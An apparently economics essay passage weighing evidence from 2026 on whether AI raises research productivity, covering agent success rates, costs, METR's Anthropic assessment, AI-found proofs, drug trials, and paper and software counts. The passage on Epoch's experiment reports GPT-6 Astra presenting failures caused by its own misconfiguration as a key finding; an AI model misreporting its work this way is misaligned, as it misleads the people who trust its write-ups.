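- Research in the model improves machines at every task in the same proportion. In reality, firms would aim it at the bottlenecks, because that is where the money is.
- The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.
- λ and β may not keep their past values. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, for example, or choose better experiments.
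- AI may be closer to a new supply of workers than to a better machine, and that supply could grow much faster than the human population.
- People and machines often do a task together, in which case better machines would also make people more productive at the bottlenecks.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because firms have always had a reason to work on their most expensive bottlenecks, and the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. The incentive would get stronger as other costs fell, but we don't know how much that would speed up automation. The objection about digital workers seems more serious. If one system could learn most jobs, firms could automate many tasks at about the same time, and a rate based on machines that each did one job would be a poor guide to the future. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building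 a model with them.

### If growth is stuck in markets

These obstacles all limit how many ideas machines could produce or how much an economy could do with them at best. Machine researchers may help less if Fort and colleagues are right that the hard part is turning ideas into growth.

How much machine researchers would help depends on why firms leave ideas unused. Suppose laboratories produce 100 useful ideas a year and firms use 40 of them. If each idea has a 40% chance of reaching a firm that can use it, producing 1,000 ideas would lead to about 400 in use. But if firms can manage only 40 changes a year, the extra 900 ideas would just give them a better selection to choose from. More researchers would not by themselves make markets more competitive, help lagging firms learn from leaders, or move customers to more productive companies.

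Machine researchers could still do much good that growth statistics don't measure. Conversable Economist suggests that longer and healthier lives might be worth more than AI's contribution to GDP. New treatments would still have to reach patients, but they could be valuable even if firms in other industries got no better at using ideas.

More machine researchers could worsen the problem in markets. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose between safe research, which combines similar ideas, and risky research, which combines ideas from distant fields. AI makes distant combinations easier to find, but it also helps rivals, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Under certain conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI takes over the first research tasks, then more cautious once it has taken over enough of them. Growth may still rise because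 small inventions arrive more often, or fall if they become small enough. Bazzichi and colleagues illustrate this theoretical result with a simulation but don't test it on data. If it is right, a government that wanted ambitious research might have to fund it directly, even if machines did the research.

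## What AI has done to research output so far

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of research, so economists can begin to compare these predictions with evidence. However, most of the evidence counts completed tasks, solved problems, papers or software, while research productivity is growth divided by research effort. A laboratory that doubles its output with AI raises its research productivity only if the extra output leads to growth and its spending less than doubles.

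### Research tasks

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

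These success rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and that choice changes over time. If researchers have learned not to delegate tasks the agents would fail, the figures overstate the agents' improvement. They seem more likely to understate it, because OpenAI noted in a September report of the same name that its researchers were delegating longer and more complex work than before. An AI classifier judged success in that report, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

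The time agents save rises faster than their success rate. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent failed.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 62% |

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% more than quadruples the saving. The example overstates the loss from failures, since a researcher can often rescue a bad attempt. In OpenAI's September figures, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

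The agents are expensive, however. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. All of that money counts as research effort. If a researcher's pay and equipment already cost $1 million a year, her results would have to improve by 60% just to keep research productivity constant. (OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, which would lower that figure.)

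OpenAI's other measures are also hard to convert into research productivity. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour, and the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. But the company's computing power had also grown, so the agents can't account for all of the increase in experiments. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

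Epoch AI ran a stricter test by giving models its own work and grading the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

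Work that scores 65% can be worse than the score suggests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from the October round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses too low, causing 22% of the runs to return no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, so anyone who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than if the experiment had not been run.

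OpenAI's agents do much better than this partly because OpenAI's researchers can give them narrow, well-defined jobs, while some of Epoch's tasks are open-ended. Epoch's test also leaves out some work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the scores will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

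### Faster progress at Anthropic

Completed tasks add to growth only if they make a technology improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring that effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

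METR based its estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

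Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Her reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps:

- Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of past progress and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
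- Software research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, multiplying progress by two or three with labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so the amount of labour has to keep rising. Cotra puts the increase needed by now at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about 12-fold.

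If Cotra is right, research productivity at Anthropic has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, because ten times the labour has only doubled the rate of progress. Most of that fall comes from labour growing faster than the computing power available for experiments, and only a little from ideas getting harder to find. But she assumed both effects, so her figure isn't independent evidence for either. Economists divide progress by spending rather than by labour, and their measure would show a smaller fall, or perhaps none, if agents do the work more cheaply than people.

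The choice of unit also matters, as it did for transistors and wheat. A point on a benchmark index isn't a percentage gain in anything a customer buys, so the index can grow twice as fast without the technology's usefulness growing twice as fast.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR as seeing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could be right even if research productivity is falling, as long as research effort keeps growing fast enough, as it did for computer chips.

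### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers need no laboratory and software can check proofs written in a formal language.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which almost all computer scientists take to mean that no fast method can do it. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

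In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding the minimum spanning tree of a network, such as the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

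Very able people had tried and failed to solve both problems, so the results are good evidence that major discoveries remained in these fields. Easy checking probably helped a great deal. An AI system can search for proofs by trial and error, as in Kortum's model, and discard thousands of bad attempts as long as checking each one takes almost no effort.

It is harder to tell how much AI has raised research productivity, even in these fields. A fair calculation would divide the number of solved problems by the cost of all attempts, including those on problems AI failed to solve, which seldom make the news. Mathematicians also built up the stock of famous open problems over many years. Suppose they had left 500 open and add 20 a year. An AI system that could solve half of them would solve 250 in its first year and only 10 in each later year, unless it improved.

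Neither result does much for economic growth directly. Since 2000, programmers have had spanning-tree algorithms so close to the theoretical ideal that the difference would not be noticeable on any real network. They mostly learn from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture which better methods are not worth looking for. Both results are major ideas by the standards of the field, but each has added roughly nothing to TFP so far, so a count of discoveries can diverge widely from growth per researcher.

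### Drugs that need trials

Drug companies can't check a candidate by computer in the same way. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval, and the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

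If research productivity is measured as approvals per unit of effort, the Insilico drug has so far added effort but no output. AI may still have made the early research much cheaper, or picked a compound that is more likely to work. But one drug isn't enough to show whether AI has raised the success rate above the 12% that DiMasi and colleagues found for drugs entering human trials. Economists will need results from dozens of AI-discovered drugs, most of which still need years of testing. Even a much better AI model would not bring those results much sooner.

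### More papers on fewer topics

Hao and others studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, as Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*. They trained a language model to recognize papers that had used AI, including earlier kinds of machine learning as well as chatbots. Scientists who had written such papers published 3.02 times as many papers as those who hadn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI research covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than other research and was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists, as researchers moved towards areas with plenty of data.

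The threefold difference does not measure AI's effect on a typical scientist's output. Early adopters probably have larger laboratories, better data and more technical skill, and would have published more anyway. Prolific scientists also have more chances to be counted as AI users.

Suppose half of all scientists write two papers and half write 20, and that 5% of papers, chosen at random, use AI. A scientist with two papers then has a 10% chance of having used AI at least once, and one with 20 papers has a 64% chance. The AI users would average 17.6 papers and the others 7.1, a ratio of 2.5, even though AI hadn't increased anyone's output. Careful adjustments can reduce this bias, but they can't easily account for differences in talent or ambition that a database doesn't record.

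The evidence that AI narrows research topics has a similar weakness. AI is most useful where data are abundant, so AI papers would cluster in those areas even if no scientist had changed subject because of AI. If the effect is real, more work would be duplicated, which would lower λ, and a count of papers would not show this harm.

Estimates that focus on recent language models are smaller. Kusumegi and others, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, studied 2.1 million preprints and found that output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. The increases were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers, so much of the gain may come from faster writing rather than faster discovery. The study also found that complex prose, once a sign of a better paper, is now a sign of a weaker one.

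Research output in mathematics also surged in 2026, before OpenAI's October releases. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics section of the main preprint archive between January and August, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. To estimate how unusual this was, they built a weighted average of other sections, mostly in physics, that had tracked mathematics closely until the end of 2025. The actual count was 11.9% higher than the 42,113 entries this average predicted.

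The 11.9% leaves out part of AI's effect, because physicists and computer scientists use AI too, and their extra papers raise the prediction. Some of the 11.9% may also have other causes, though the timing fits AI. The share of active authors with at least five submissions in eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and single-author submissions rose by 54.7%. The surge in solo work could mean that AI is easing the burden of knowledge by supplying some of the expertise that colleagues used to, or that people are using AI to write more papers with less in them.

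Nee and colleagues treat the number of entries as a measure of information flow, not of knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues likewise conclude that AI has raised the number of papers and citations, but that novelty and breakthroughs have not risen similarly. Some of the research they cite on novelty and breakthroughs is too old to show this. Park and colleagues' 2023 paper on disruption and the work on breakthroughs from 2011 and 2020 all used data from before the current generation of AI. Whether AI-assisted papers contain fewer important ideas is still mostly an open question.

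AI does not seem to have reduced the human help behind each paper, at least in economics. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared papers by the same economist that did and did not disclose the use of AI. Economists thanked 0.55 more research assistants by name in the papers that disclosed it than in the others, which averaged 0.83. The papers that disclosed it were also about a tenth longer, mostly in their appendices. The extra assistants appeared only in papers where AI was used for work such as coding or data analysis, not in those where it was used only for writing.

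Fourie's explanation is that economists take on broader projects when analysis takes less work. Careful authors may also be more likely both to disclose AI use and to thank their assistants, and the acknowledgements don't record hours worked. But if the explanation is right, AI is raising research effort per paper, and a simple count of papers per economist would understate its effect. It isn't clear whether the longer appendices contain anything useful.

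### More code than software

In software, researchers can track AI's effects further, from writing code to publishing a product to finding users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A project needs design, testing and decisions as well as code, and those tasks are weak links if AI doesn't speed them up. Suppose a release takes 100 days, 36 of them spent coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 days, the release takes 77, and a team can publish 30% more software in a year. A 180% increase in coding activity is therefore compatible with a 30% increase in published software if coding was a little over a third of the work. This check is rough because 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity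 is not quite the same as faster coding. Developers may also write more code than they need when writing it takes less effort.

The number of software releases is a closer measure of ideas in use than the number of lines of code, but it doesn't measure growth. If downloads have hardly changed, either the additional programs are less useful than the old ones or users have no time for them. Fort and colleagues found a similar gap between patents and growth.

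### Productivity statistics

None of this is clearly visible in national productivity figures yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American business was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

A modest effect of AI on research would not be visible in growth figures anyway. In Charles Jones's accounting, new ideas add about one percentage point a year to American growth. If AI made all research 10% more effective and firms used the results at once, growth would rise by 0.1 points, far less than it varies from year to year. Castellacci and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise TFP by 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. That estimate may be too low, because it covers savings on work people already do and leaves out faster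 scientific discovery. But nobody could confirm or refute it with the figures for 2026.

If useful discoveries doubled across the economy, growth would eventually rise by about one percentage point, which would be visible in the statistics. But new ideas take years to reach production, and AI has been doing substantial research on its own for only about a year. The statistics therefore rule out little more than a large, immediate effect on growth.

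AI may be lowering measured research productivity for now, because laboratories' spending on agents and computing power counts as research effort immediately, while any resulting growth comes later. Dividing this year's growth by this year's effort would probably show productivity still falling, even if AI had made every researcher much better at finding ideas.
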